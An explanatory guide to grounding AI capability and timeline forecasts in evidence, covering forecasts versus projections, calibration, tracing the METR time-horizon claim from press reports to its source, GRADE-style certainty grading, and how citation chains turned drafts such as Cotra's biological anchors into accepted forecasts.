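# How to ground AI forecasts in scientific evidence and report their uncertainty

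## What AI forecasts claim and what they rest on

AI forecasts are estimates of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when they will be able to do it, and how they will affect economies and societies. Governments use these forecasts to plan regulation and prepare for emergencies, companies use them to plan investment, and research institutes use them to decide what to study. Foresight practitioners, who prepare the forecasts, draw on tests of current systems, statistics, models of how progress happens, and expert opinion.

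Much of the work on AI forecasting concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the work people do at least as well as they do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier across several methods. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047. Part of this roughly fourteen-year gap comes from the questions, since Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. Language models drafted most of the review's text and the researchers then checked it, so anyone who relies on a detail should also check the original source.

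### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of how probable a future event or value is, given present knowledge. In the survey, for example, researchers' median forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. This is a claim about the actual future, and later events can provide evidence for or against it.

A projection is a calculation of what would follow if stated assumptions held, without a claim that they will. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many AI tests into one capability scale, has a simple example. The best systems had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so three more years at that pace would add about 1.65 units and bring the score to around 4.4 by October 2028. This projection has no probability attached, and it leaves out the causes of the trend. Slower growth in computing power could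 lower the score, and AI systems that help with AI research could raise it.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, with or without a probability. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. It describes a path from the AI systems of that year through automated AI research to very rapid gains in capability. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate for general AI from about 2027 to about 2030. His forecast changed without any change to the story, which is a good reason to distinguish scenarios from forecasts.

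Climate scientists have worked with these distinctions for decades, because future warming depends partly on how much people choose to emit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "forecast" for an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve (IPCC, 2018). The IPCC's *Glossary* defines a projection as conditional on assumptions that may not come true. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely".

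Projections about AI are easily mistaken for forecasts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, wrote that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". A summary that omits the "if" clause turns this projection into a forecast that nobody argued for. Labels do little to prevent the confusion. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that even in climate research, some studies use the word "scenario" for a best guess.

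### Probabilities, intervals and calibration

A forecast that gives general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 also gives a 50% chance that it will arrive later or never. People often misread this as "Experts expect general AI in 2047", but 2047 is the median, which need not be the most likely year.

An interval gives two ends and the probability that the true value lies between them. In an invented example, an analyst who gives an 80% interval of 2029 to 2060, with equal chances on either side, puts a 10% chance on arrival before 2029 and a 10% chance on arrival after 2060 or never. The 2033 and 2047 medians above do not form such an interval, because nobody attached a probability to the years between them. The IPCC similarly warns that the spread of climate model results is not necessarily a formal estimate of uncertainty, even when expressed as a standard deviation.

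Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 50 unrelated events, about 35 of them should happen. Chance could easily make it 32 or 38, but a count of 25 would suggest overconfidence. A single event provides very little evidence about calibration, since things with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. A forecaster can also be calibrated without being informative. For example, someone who gives heads a 50% chance before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone predict a particular toss.

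### Fixing the target

A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right. The example comes from Sarma and colleagues, who separate three stages that forecasters tend to run together:

- Capability existence: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- Operational deployment: people have built the ability into widely used products or workflows, but broad social effects have yet to appear.
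- Societal transformation onset: AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

The researcher is forecasting a technology's existence, which can come long before the transformation the economist is forecasting. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up takes far less change than reorganising a firm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divide the stages in between into access, adoption and diffusion, and note that access alone creates no economic value because firms also need skills, usable data and new ways of working. Effects may also differ by country. The Panel cite a relative fall in employment among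 young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, alongside Danish data with effects near zero. A forecast of "the labour-market impact of AI" is therefore not fully specified unless it names a country.

Which stage to forecast depends on the decision. Someone defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to know when the capability will exist, because it can do harm before it is widely released. An education ministry can focus on effects in the labour market instead.

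Even within one stage, "general AI" covers a family of targets. Sarma and colleagues list eight, and each leaves a forecaster something to settle.

| Target | What would count | What a forecaster still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Performs most economically valuable work at or above human level | Which tasks, and how many make "most" |
| High-level machine intelligence | Carries out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Who counts as typical; whether physical work counts |
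| Top-expert-dominating AI | Matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Who the best are, and how many exceptions "virtually" allows |
| Cognitive equivalence | Matches a well-educated adult across core mental abilities | How to weigh memory against, say, reasoning |
| Autonomous goal pursuit | Forms and pursues complex goals in many domains without human instructions on method | How much human help is too much |
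| Recursive self-improvement | Automates all or nearly all of AI research and development | How to measure the automated share |
| Research automation | Conducts novel science at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment | Which fields, and what is novel |
| Transformative AI | Changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Which statistic, and over what period |

The labels do not have fixed meanings. The RAND review uses "high-level machine intelligence" in two senses: the one in the table, and the much harder "outperforming humans at every task" used for the 2047 median. Such differences in wording can shift survey answers by decades. In wargames in 2024, participants also recommended very different policy measures depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

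Some researchers object that general AI has no clear threshold to forecast, because AI abilities are so uneven. A system may write expert code and fail at elementary physical reasoning. The objection is weaker when the definition requires a system to do every task, since that threshold is at least clear. But uneven abilities still make progress hard to judge. A system that beats people in 80% of domains might be very near general AI or very far from it, depending on the remaining 20%.

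Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, says a dated forecast should include a defined target, a variable that tracks progress towards it, and a rule for deciding when a system has reached it. A target of this kind might be "before 1 January 2029, an AI agent completes software tasks that take a skilled programmer 40 hours, in at least half of its attempts, on a named set of tasks." This is much narrower than general AI, but two people who disagree about it now could agree later on who was right.

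### Four kinds of evidence

Measurements of current systems are the most direct evidence. Most come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It also reports that top scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. Another widely used measure is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

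A score depends on the test conditions as well as the system. Costa lists the version of the test, the prompting method, the computing budget for each attempt, the judge and the date. Changing any one of these can change the score even if the system stays the same. A score also doesn't measure what happens when people use the system at work. Coding benchmarks, for example, would have given no indication of the results of a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. Experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early that year, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

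Fitting a trend to repeated measurements also gives a rate of change. Training compute, the total computation that goes into building a model, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year for leading models since 2010. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. Sarma and colleagues project that AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if the longer trend continues, and as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster one does. A trend can establish that change has been regular and how fast it was, but not what caused it, so it can't be used to predict a plateau or a breakthrough.

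Causal models are meant to explain why AI advances. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built an influential one called Biological Anchors. It starts from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, works out how much might be needed to train a comparable system, and projects when developers could afford it. The median forecast was around 2050, but later analysts who put newer trend data into such models got dates around 2030. The great strength of this approach is that every assumption is explicit, so others can challenge it. Its weakness is that the results depend heavily on those assumptions. Estimates of brain computation differ by orders of magnitude, and the model also assumes that equal computation would produce equal ability.

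Forecasts get firmer support from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add computing power and data. It is much less clear how much a drop in error improves general ability, and there is little public data for checking the link. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR horizon. Even a smooth line through seven points cannot separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms or data.

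Expert judgement is the remaining kind, and the only one that can address questions with no data at all, such as whether present methods can ever produce general AI. Practitioners collect it through surveys, forecasting platforms and structured panels. It establishes what informed people believe and how much they disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also treat the capital spending of large technology firms as an implicit forecast. This spending is informative but hard to interpret, because the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions too, and some may spend mainly for fear of being beaten by a rival.

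The RAND review calls these methods independent and cites the fact that their results all moved in the same direction as a reason for more confidence. The methods seem somewhat less independent than that, because experts read the same benchmark charts as everyone else and models of causes use fitted trends as inputs. One flawed measurement could therefore shift the results of several methods at once.

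### What is unusual about AI evidence

Much of the evidence is never published in a journal. Sarma and colleagues found the forecasting literature mostly on research organisations' blogs, in online forums and on prediction platforms. In Costa's audit, six of 71 quantitative results came from peer-reviewed publications and 52 from a single METR programme. (The audit is a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, and these shares describe only its selected sample.) A defensible reason for bypassing journals is that few could review a paper before its subject was out of date. In late 2025, for example, four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days.

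Developers also evaluate their own models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies largely design the methods used to evaluate their models' safety, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Capability scores have similar problems. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its own model's result.

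Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between leading models within months or a few years. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% against roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, with barely any difference between them. Some of the rise may reflect test questions leaking into training data. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57% of the time. A forecaster who wants a ten-year series therefore has to join results from several benchmarks, and each join is a source of error.

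Finally, the arrival of general AI is a single event, and Sarma and colleagues held that it had not occurred as of early 2026. Forecasters therefore have no track record of predicting it, unlike weather forecasters, who find out every day whether they were right. AI forecasts may also affect the outcome they predict, since a forecast of fast progress can attract money and talent that speed progress up.

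Other fields have dealt with parts of this problem. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasting with early climate projection and pandemic modelling, which also had high stakes and involved events too rare to provide regular feedback. AI forecasters can borrow climate science's distinction between projections and forecasts, and its graded language for confidence. But climate projections rest on physics, and no comparably settled theory connects computing power with AI ability. Medicine has rules for ranking studies by how well their design guards against error. Intelligence analysts have tied words such as "likely" to numerical ranges, and decision researchers have worked out how to question experts, combine their answers and score them afterwards.

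## Tracing a claim to its source and grading the evidence

Claims about AI progress often reach a forecaster third-hand or worse. A research group measures something, an official body summarises the measurement, and a news agency summarises the summary. Even if every writer does a reasonable job, the last version can suggest a forecast that the measurement doesn't support. Before using such a claim, a forecaster should trace it to the people who collected the data and judge how far their evidence supports it.

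### Five steps

1. Find the first source, meaning the people who collected the data.
2. Note what they measured, on which systems and tasks, when, and who they were.
3. List the qualifiers: every word that limits the finding, such as a type of task, a success rate or an "if".
4. Check whether anyone has since corrected, updated or repeated the work.
5. Grade how well the evidence supports the claim in the exact words the forecast will use.

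Tracing a claim to its source can be enough to narrow it considerably. In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. The only reference is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, so the figure comes from one company's account of itself. In the body of the report, the Panel also credits laboratories that automate their experiments with more than ten times the "data throughput" (the amount of data collected in a given time) in materials discovery. In the executive summary, this became a tenfold increase in the speed of discovery, which is a much bigger claim because a laboratory can collect ten times the data without making ten times the discoveries.

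The second step is to check both when the data were collected and when they were published, because data can be much older than the publication that contains them. A forecast should give the date of the data. Sarma and colleagues cite the survey behind the 2047 median as "Grace et al., 2025" because the journal article came out in October 2025, but the researchers had answered the questions in 2023. Anyone who relies on the citation will mistake two-year-old opinions for current ones. Even a few months matter for measurements of AI systems. In a January 2026 post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its first paper.

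The fourth step often finds no independent check of the claim. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This was a small pilot that Navaie coded alone, the 95% interval for the true share of papers citing such a check extends to 27.8%, and papers on forecasting may differ. But nine of the ten included some substantive discussion of their own limitations, so a reader who opens the original paper has a good chance of finding the qualifiers even when nobody has repeated the work.

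### From the newspapers back to METR

On 1 July 2026 Reuters reported on the UN panel's first report. Its story, published in The Straits Times as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, included the claim that AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months". The Express Tribune (2026) ran the story under the same headline and moved the claim into the subheading. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* says the complexity of the tasks AI models can accomplish "has been doubling every few months". UN News (2026), the UN's news service, used nearly the same words but attributed the finding to "researchers".

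The Panel makes a narrower claim in its report's executive summary, attributing to "one study" the finding that "the length of certain software tasks" has been doubling every four to seven months. The summary has no reference for the study, but a chart later in the report identifies the measure as METR's time horizon. The chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months, shortening to 4.6 months from October 2024. The Panel adapted the chart from the research group Epoch AI, and the accompanying text cites a METR web page as it stood on 8 May 2026.

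That page, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, leads to the original research. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and used the results to estimate each AI model's 50% time horizon, which was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. The seven-month doubling time also comes from this paper. Press versions of the claim dropped its qualifiers, but METR now cites the paper with one added to the title, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

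Tracing the claim also shows that "four to seven months" combines estimates for two periods. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives seven months as the pace since 2019 and four months as a possible faster pace in 2024. Someone who reads the range as a margin of error might settle on five and a half months, which METR proposed for neither period.

| Version | What doubles | Which tasks | Success rate | Whose finding |
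|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Length, in skilled-human time | Software and research tasks | 50% | Their own |
| Panel, executive summary | Length | "Certain software tasks" | Omitted | "One study" |
| Reuters, in The Straits Times | Complexity | Any | Omitted | The UN report |
| UN News | Complexity | Any | Omitted | "Researchers", via the UN report |
| Engadget | Complexity | Any | Omitted | The UN report |

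The journalists' use of "complexity" is partly understandable, because the caption under the Panel's own chart describes the time horizon as measuring "the complexity of software engineering and research tasks", and METR calls it a measure of difficulty. But complexity has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what it would mean for a task to become twice as complex, whereas anyone can check whether a two-hour task has become a four-hour task. Length also misses part of what makes work hard. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

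Reuters also altered the Panel's projection about tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. In The Straits Times, AI is "potentially" able to complete work that takes "humans" days or weeks. This version keeps the hedge but omits the "if" clause and refers to people in general rather than programmers.

Keeping the qualifiers takes very little space. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* covered a similar passage from the International AI Safety Report and kept "a study", "certain software engineering tasks" and the condition that the rate of progress continues, all within two sentences.

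### How the forecast changes

Suppose a ministry wants to know when AI agents will manage tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, or roughly five hours. If growth is steady, the waiting time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

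Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings. These would take 12 months at the faster pace and 21 months at the slower one, so the projected date falls between late 2026 and late summer 2027. The projection applies to tasks like METR's and to success in half of attempts.

An official who had read only about "task complexity" might apply the same dates to any office work done on a computer. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through websites and programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, although they were growing at similar rates. If they are still 50 times shorter, they start at six minutes and need between eight and nine doublings to reach 40 hours, which would happen between late 2028 and late 2030. The time horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, so an eightfold gain would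 take five years. These comparisons are rough, because METR warns that the data for individual domains are noisy, and the computer-use results date from March 2025. But dropping the word "software" moves the forecast by two to three years, far more than choosing between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time does.

The missing success rate matters just as much to a ministry that wants to rely on the system. According to METR, some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, and its tests cannot measure a time horizon at 99%. For such tasks, the forecaster should say that tracing the claim to its source does not yield a date.

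Checking for corrections turns up three that matter. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method, and on 8 May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 40-hour target in the example is well above that limit, so nobody could use the current tasks to confirm that a system had reached it.

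METR ran all of these checks itself. The closest thing to outside support is its analysis of tests that other groups had built, where time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. This makes it less likely that the trend is a quirk of METR's tasks, but a replication by another group would be stronger evidence because it would also test METR's method.

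### When a language model writes the summary

Language models now write some of the summaries in these chains. Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND review began as machine-written drafts, listed the errors they had to correct. Some citations had the wrong year or referred to the wrong version of a paper, some quotations were attributed to the wrong author, and some cited papers did not exist. The drafts also included outdated information, conflated distinct concepts and overstated how confident the sources were.

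The researchers describe the citation errors as occasional but give no counts, so readers can't tell how many to expect. They saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction. This is only modestly reassuring, because people correcting individual mistakes could easily miss a bias that all the models share.

An invented citation is fairly easy to catch, since a search for the paper fails, but overstated confidence is harder to catch because the paper exists, is on the right subject, and has a finding that resembles the sentence in the draft. Only someone who reads the original will notice that the draft shortened "certain software tasks" to "tasks". The RAND team checked all citations against the original sources, and in a final pass each of the four coauthors independently reviewed every reference. A forecaster with less time can let a model search for sources, as long as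 a person reads the original passage before the claim goes into a forecast.

### How GRADE rates evidence

Once the original claim is clear, the remaining step is to judge how strongly the evidence supports it. Medicine has a widely used system for this called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. At the top level, raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. At the bottom, they think it is probably substantially different. (GRADE's "certainty" is separate from the IPCC's confidence levels, which also take account of agreement among experts.)

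A GRADE rating covers all the evidence on one outcome. A drug can have high-certainty evidence that it relieves pain and low-certainty evidence that it prolongs life. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens, starts at low, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. Raters then check for five kinds of problem, usually taking off one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

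| Reason to mark down | The problem | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study push its result in one direction | A developer rates its own models |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | Studies of AI and jobs find a fall in one country and almost nothing in another |
| Indirectness | The people, treatment or outcome differ from those in the question | Open-source programmers stand in for AI researchers |
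| Imprecision | There are too few data to rule out very different answers | METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under 2 hours to over 20 |
| Publication bias | Unwelcome results stay unpublished | A company releases only the tests on which its model did well |

Raters can also mark observational evidence up when the effect is very large, when a bigger dose produces a bigger effect, or when the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. They seldom mark up evidence that already has serious flaws.

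The grade for a claim about METR's trend depends heavily on how the claim is worded. One version is that the length of METR's software tasks that leading systems complete half the time, called the time horizon, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The evidence is observational, so certainty starts at low. But the time horizon rose from seconds to hours, and ordinary errors in measuring how long people take on the tasks could hardly produce a change that large. METR points out that the slope changes little whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a time horizon of half a second or three seconds. The size of the change therefore raises the certainty to moderate.

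The recent four-month pace deserves a lower grade, probably low, because most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated human completion times. According to METR, a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the claim is about everyday software work, the seven-month trend also falls to low, because real projects are messier and draw on background knowledge that METR's tasks leave out. A claim about the complexity of everything AI does would rate very low. Another rater might grade any of these claims one level higher or lower, but their order would be hard to dispute.

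### Where GRADE fits AI badly

Doctors and researchers designed GRADE mainly to judge whether treatments work. A benchmark score has no treated and untreated groups to compare, so its starting level of certainty is somewhat arbitrary. Treating it as observational evidence, as above, is cautious but may underrate a careful measurement.

Indirectness causes more trouble because an AI model may be two generations old by the time a study of it ends, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. If raters mark down every study of an older system, nearly all AI evidence will get the lowest grades, and the grades will no longer separate good studies from poor ones. It seems better to mark down a study only when the system's age could change the answer, and to note in which direction. For example, the Panel called the results of tests of AI agents on AI research tasks "a floor, not a ceiling"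 because they were already out of date.

Publication bias is also hard to assess. Medical researchers register many trials in advance, so reviewers can look for trials that never reported results. AI companies have no comparable register for their internal tests. METR publishes its measurements once it is confident in them, but on the page the Panel cited, it warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record and gave no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

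GRADE's ratings also concern effects, but a forecast must further assume that a trend will continue. A forecaster can have moderate certainty about a past trend and still doubt that it will last another two years, so confidence in the projection should be no higher than the grade for the past trend.

Navaie proposes a separate code for AI safety research, with eight principles, each scored on three levels. The code calls for stronger evidence when a failure would be severe or irreversible, which makes sense for someone deciding whether to release a system. For a forecast, it is clearer to leave the stakes out of the grade, because the severity of an outcome doesn't affect how well the evidence supports a prediction of it. The people who act on the forecast can then decide how much evidence they need.

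### Is AI speeding up AI research?

This claim matters to forecasters because AI that speeds up its own development could make every trend steeper, but it is too vague to grade as it stands. GRADE users begin by naming the people, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. Here the people could be researchers at leading AI companies in mid-2026, the treatment could be the AI tools they now use, the comparison could be the same work without those tools, and the outcome could be the time it takes to reach a given research result. Most of the available evidence is about other outcomes.

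Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. On this index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. This creates a serious risk of bias, because a model may share the blind spots of the system it rates, and the company benefits from a high figure. Still, the raters' standards would have had to shift sharply within six months to account for the whole rise. Low certainty seems fair for the claim that Claude now does more of this work.

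The index is much weaker evidence about speed. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, the work that Claude leads now takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then take 74% of the time it used to, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be smaller, because people have to supervise and check the work, or larger, if Claude also speeds up the work it doesn't lead. On the original assumptions, AI would have to lead half of the work for research to be twice as fast.

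Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and testing report for a model released in September 2026, addresses the question more directly. The company reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which is consistent with a smaller gain, such as 30% or 50%. This is also a self-assessment, although the company's interests are harder to judge in this case because rapid progress attracts regulators as well as investors. The evidence is observational, and nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without AI, so certainty about the effect on pace is very low.

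Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested whether agents could do research by themselves. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. As evidence on speed, this study also rates very low, because it covers only two cases and agents that fail alone may still save time for a researcher who works with them.

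The only randomised evidence here is METR's 2025 trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Evidence from a randomised trial starts at high certainty, but these participants were open-source programmers using tools from early 2025. Applying the result to AI researchers in mid-2026 introduces very serious indirectness, which together with some imprecision lowers the certainty to very low. The trial is more useful as a warning about self-reports, since the programmers believed the tools had made them faster. Researchers who say AI speeds up their work could be making the same mistake.

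Researchers can't calculate the speed-up from time horizons. METR notes that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix. Calculating the speed-up would require records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking results and writing code themselves.

| Claim | Main evidence | Main weakness | Certainty |
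|---|---|---|---|
| Claude does more of Anthropic's research work than in February 2026 | R&D Automation Index | Anthropic's models made the ratings | Low |
| AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research alone | Kirgis and colleagues | Two case studies | Very low |
| AI tools make AI researchers faster | METR's 2025 trial, which points the other way | Different programmers, older tools | Very low |
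| AI has doubled the pace of AI progress | Opus 5.5 system card, which points the other way | Self-assessment with no comparison group | Very low |

AI may be speeding up research a good deal even though the certainty of the evidence is very low, because the existing studies would be poorly suited to detecting such an effect. A forecaster who needs a figure should present it as an assumption and show how the forecast changes without it. A company could produce better evidence by randomly assigning research tasks to be done with or without AI and having outside researchers judge the results without knowing which were which.

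## How early speculative work comes to be treated as settled

A forecaster can grade a claim as low certainty and then find dozens of papers that state it as fact. A claim can come to be treated as fact without any new evidence when later writers drop the caveats or mistake many citations of one source for independent support. Sometimes writers use a tentative number because nobody has published another, or keep using a result after the conditions behind it have changed.

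### How citations build authority

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how one medical claim spread. The claim is that β-amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also accumulates in and injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found 242 that discussed the claim. He collected the 675 citations these papers used to support their statements and classified each as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the work for 17% of the papers.

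Greenberg then compared ten papers that reported experimental data. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of those four probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group. The six critical papers received 6%, although nobody had published a rebuttal of their results.

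Most of the apparent support came from papers with no data on the question. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim, and 95% of them passed through four review articles by a single research group, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. A newcomer would have seen many papers that agreed, with little sign of how few experiments supported them.

Some early papers hypothesised that β-amyloid appears before other muscle damage, and later papers cited them as if this were a fact. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim were to papers that did not mention the timing. In another study, researchers found no β-amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited the study as confirmation.

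Greenberg studied how people came to believe the claim and did not test whether it was true. He also studied only one claim, so his figures can't show how common the problem is. But Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, found something similar on a larger scale. They examined 3,693 documents connected with two familiar figures, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited in support contained original data. The earliest source they found for the 40% figure was a projection of how much of the grain supply in 2000 would have to come from irrigated land.

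Puy and colleagues also found that citations turned an uncertain claim into a firm one in 9% of the chains but did the reverse in about 8%, so repetition doesn't always make a claim sound more certain. A poorly supported number also isn't necessarily wrong. When they recalculated irrigation's share of water withdrawals from the available data, they got a range of 45% to 90%, which includes the familiar 70%.

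AI forecasting is probably more exposed to these problems than medicine, because it has fewer rival estimates and AI systems change so quickly. Its caveats are also easy to lose. Navaie found that alignment papers rarely add a structured account of uncertainty to their discussion of limitations, and a paragraph of limitations is easier to leave out of a summary than an error range attached to the main number.

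### A draft that became the standard forecast

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is a draft report on when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI). Cotra described the work as unfinished, said it did not represent the view of her employer, Open Philanthropy, and asked people not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting the main graphs on social media.

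Cotra began with the human brain, which she estimated to perform the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, to allow for the designs available in 2020. From the proportions of existing neural networks, she then estimated that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The computation needed for training follows from this formula:

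training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs to process as much data as a person takes in each second. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many seconds of such data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train them. If F is 10¹⁶, H is nine hours (32,400 seconds) and training takes 22 trillion data points, the product of the three is about 7 × 10³³ operations. Cotra thought H could be anything from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

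She also considered other ways to use biology as a guide and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the draft, lists them with their median estimates.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback takes seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
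| Genome | The model has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

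Cotra projected three trends to convert operations into dates. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025. Together, these trends multiply the effective computation available for a training run by about 2.5 a year. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so reaching the medium-horizon figure of 3 × 10³⁴ would take 29 years, until 2049. This simplified calculation ignores the limits Cotra placed on each trend and the faster growth she expected before 2025, but it comes close to her answer. Her full model gave an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her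 conservative and aggressive versions had medians of 2090 and 2040, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

The draft soon became influential. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, called the method his "biggest non-trust-based input" on the timing of transformative AI. Epoch AI reported anecdotally that people had already used the results in AI governance work, but thought few had read all 200-odd pages. There was also little to compare the draft with. When Epoch AI combined five model-based forecasts, it gave Cotra's half of the total weight. Three of the others had medians after 2100, and the fourth, with a median of 2064, received 3%.

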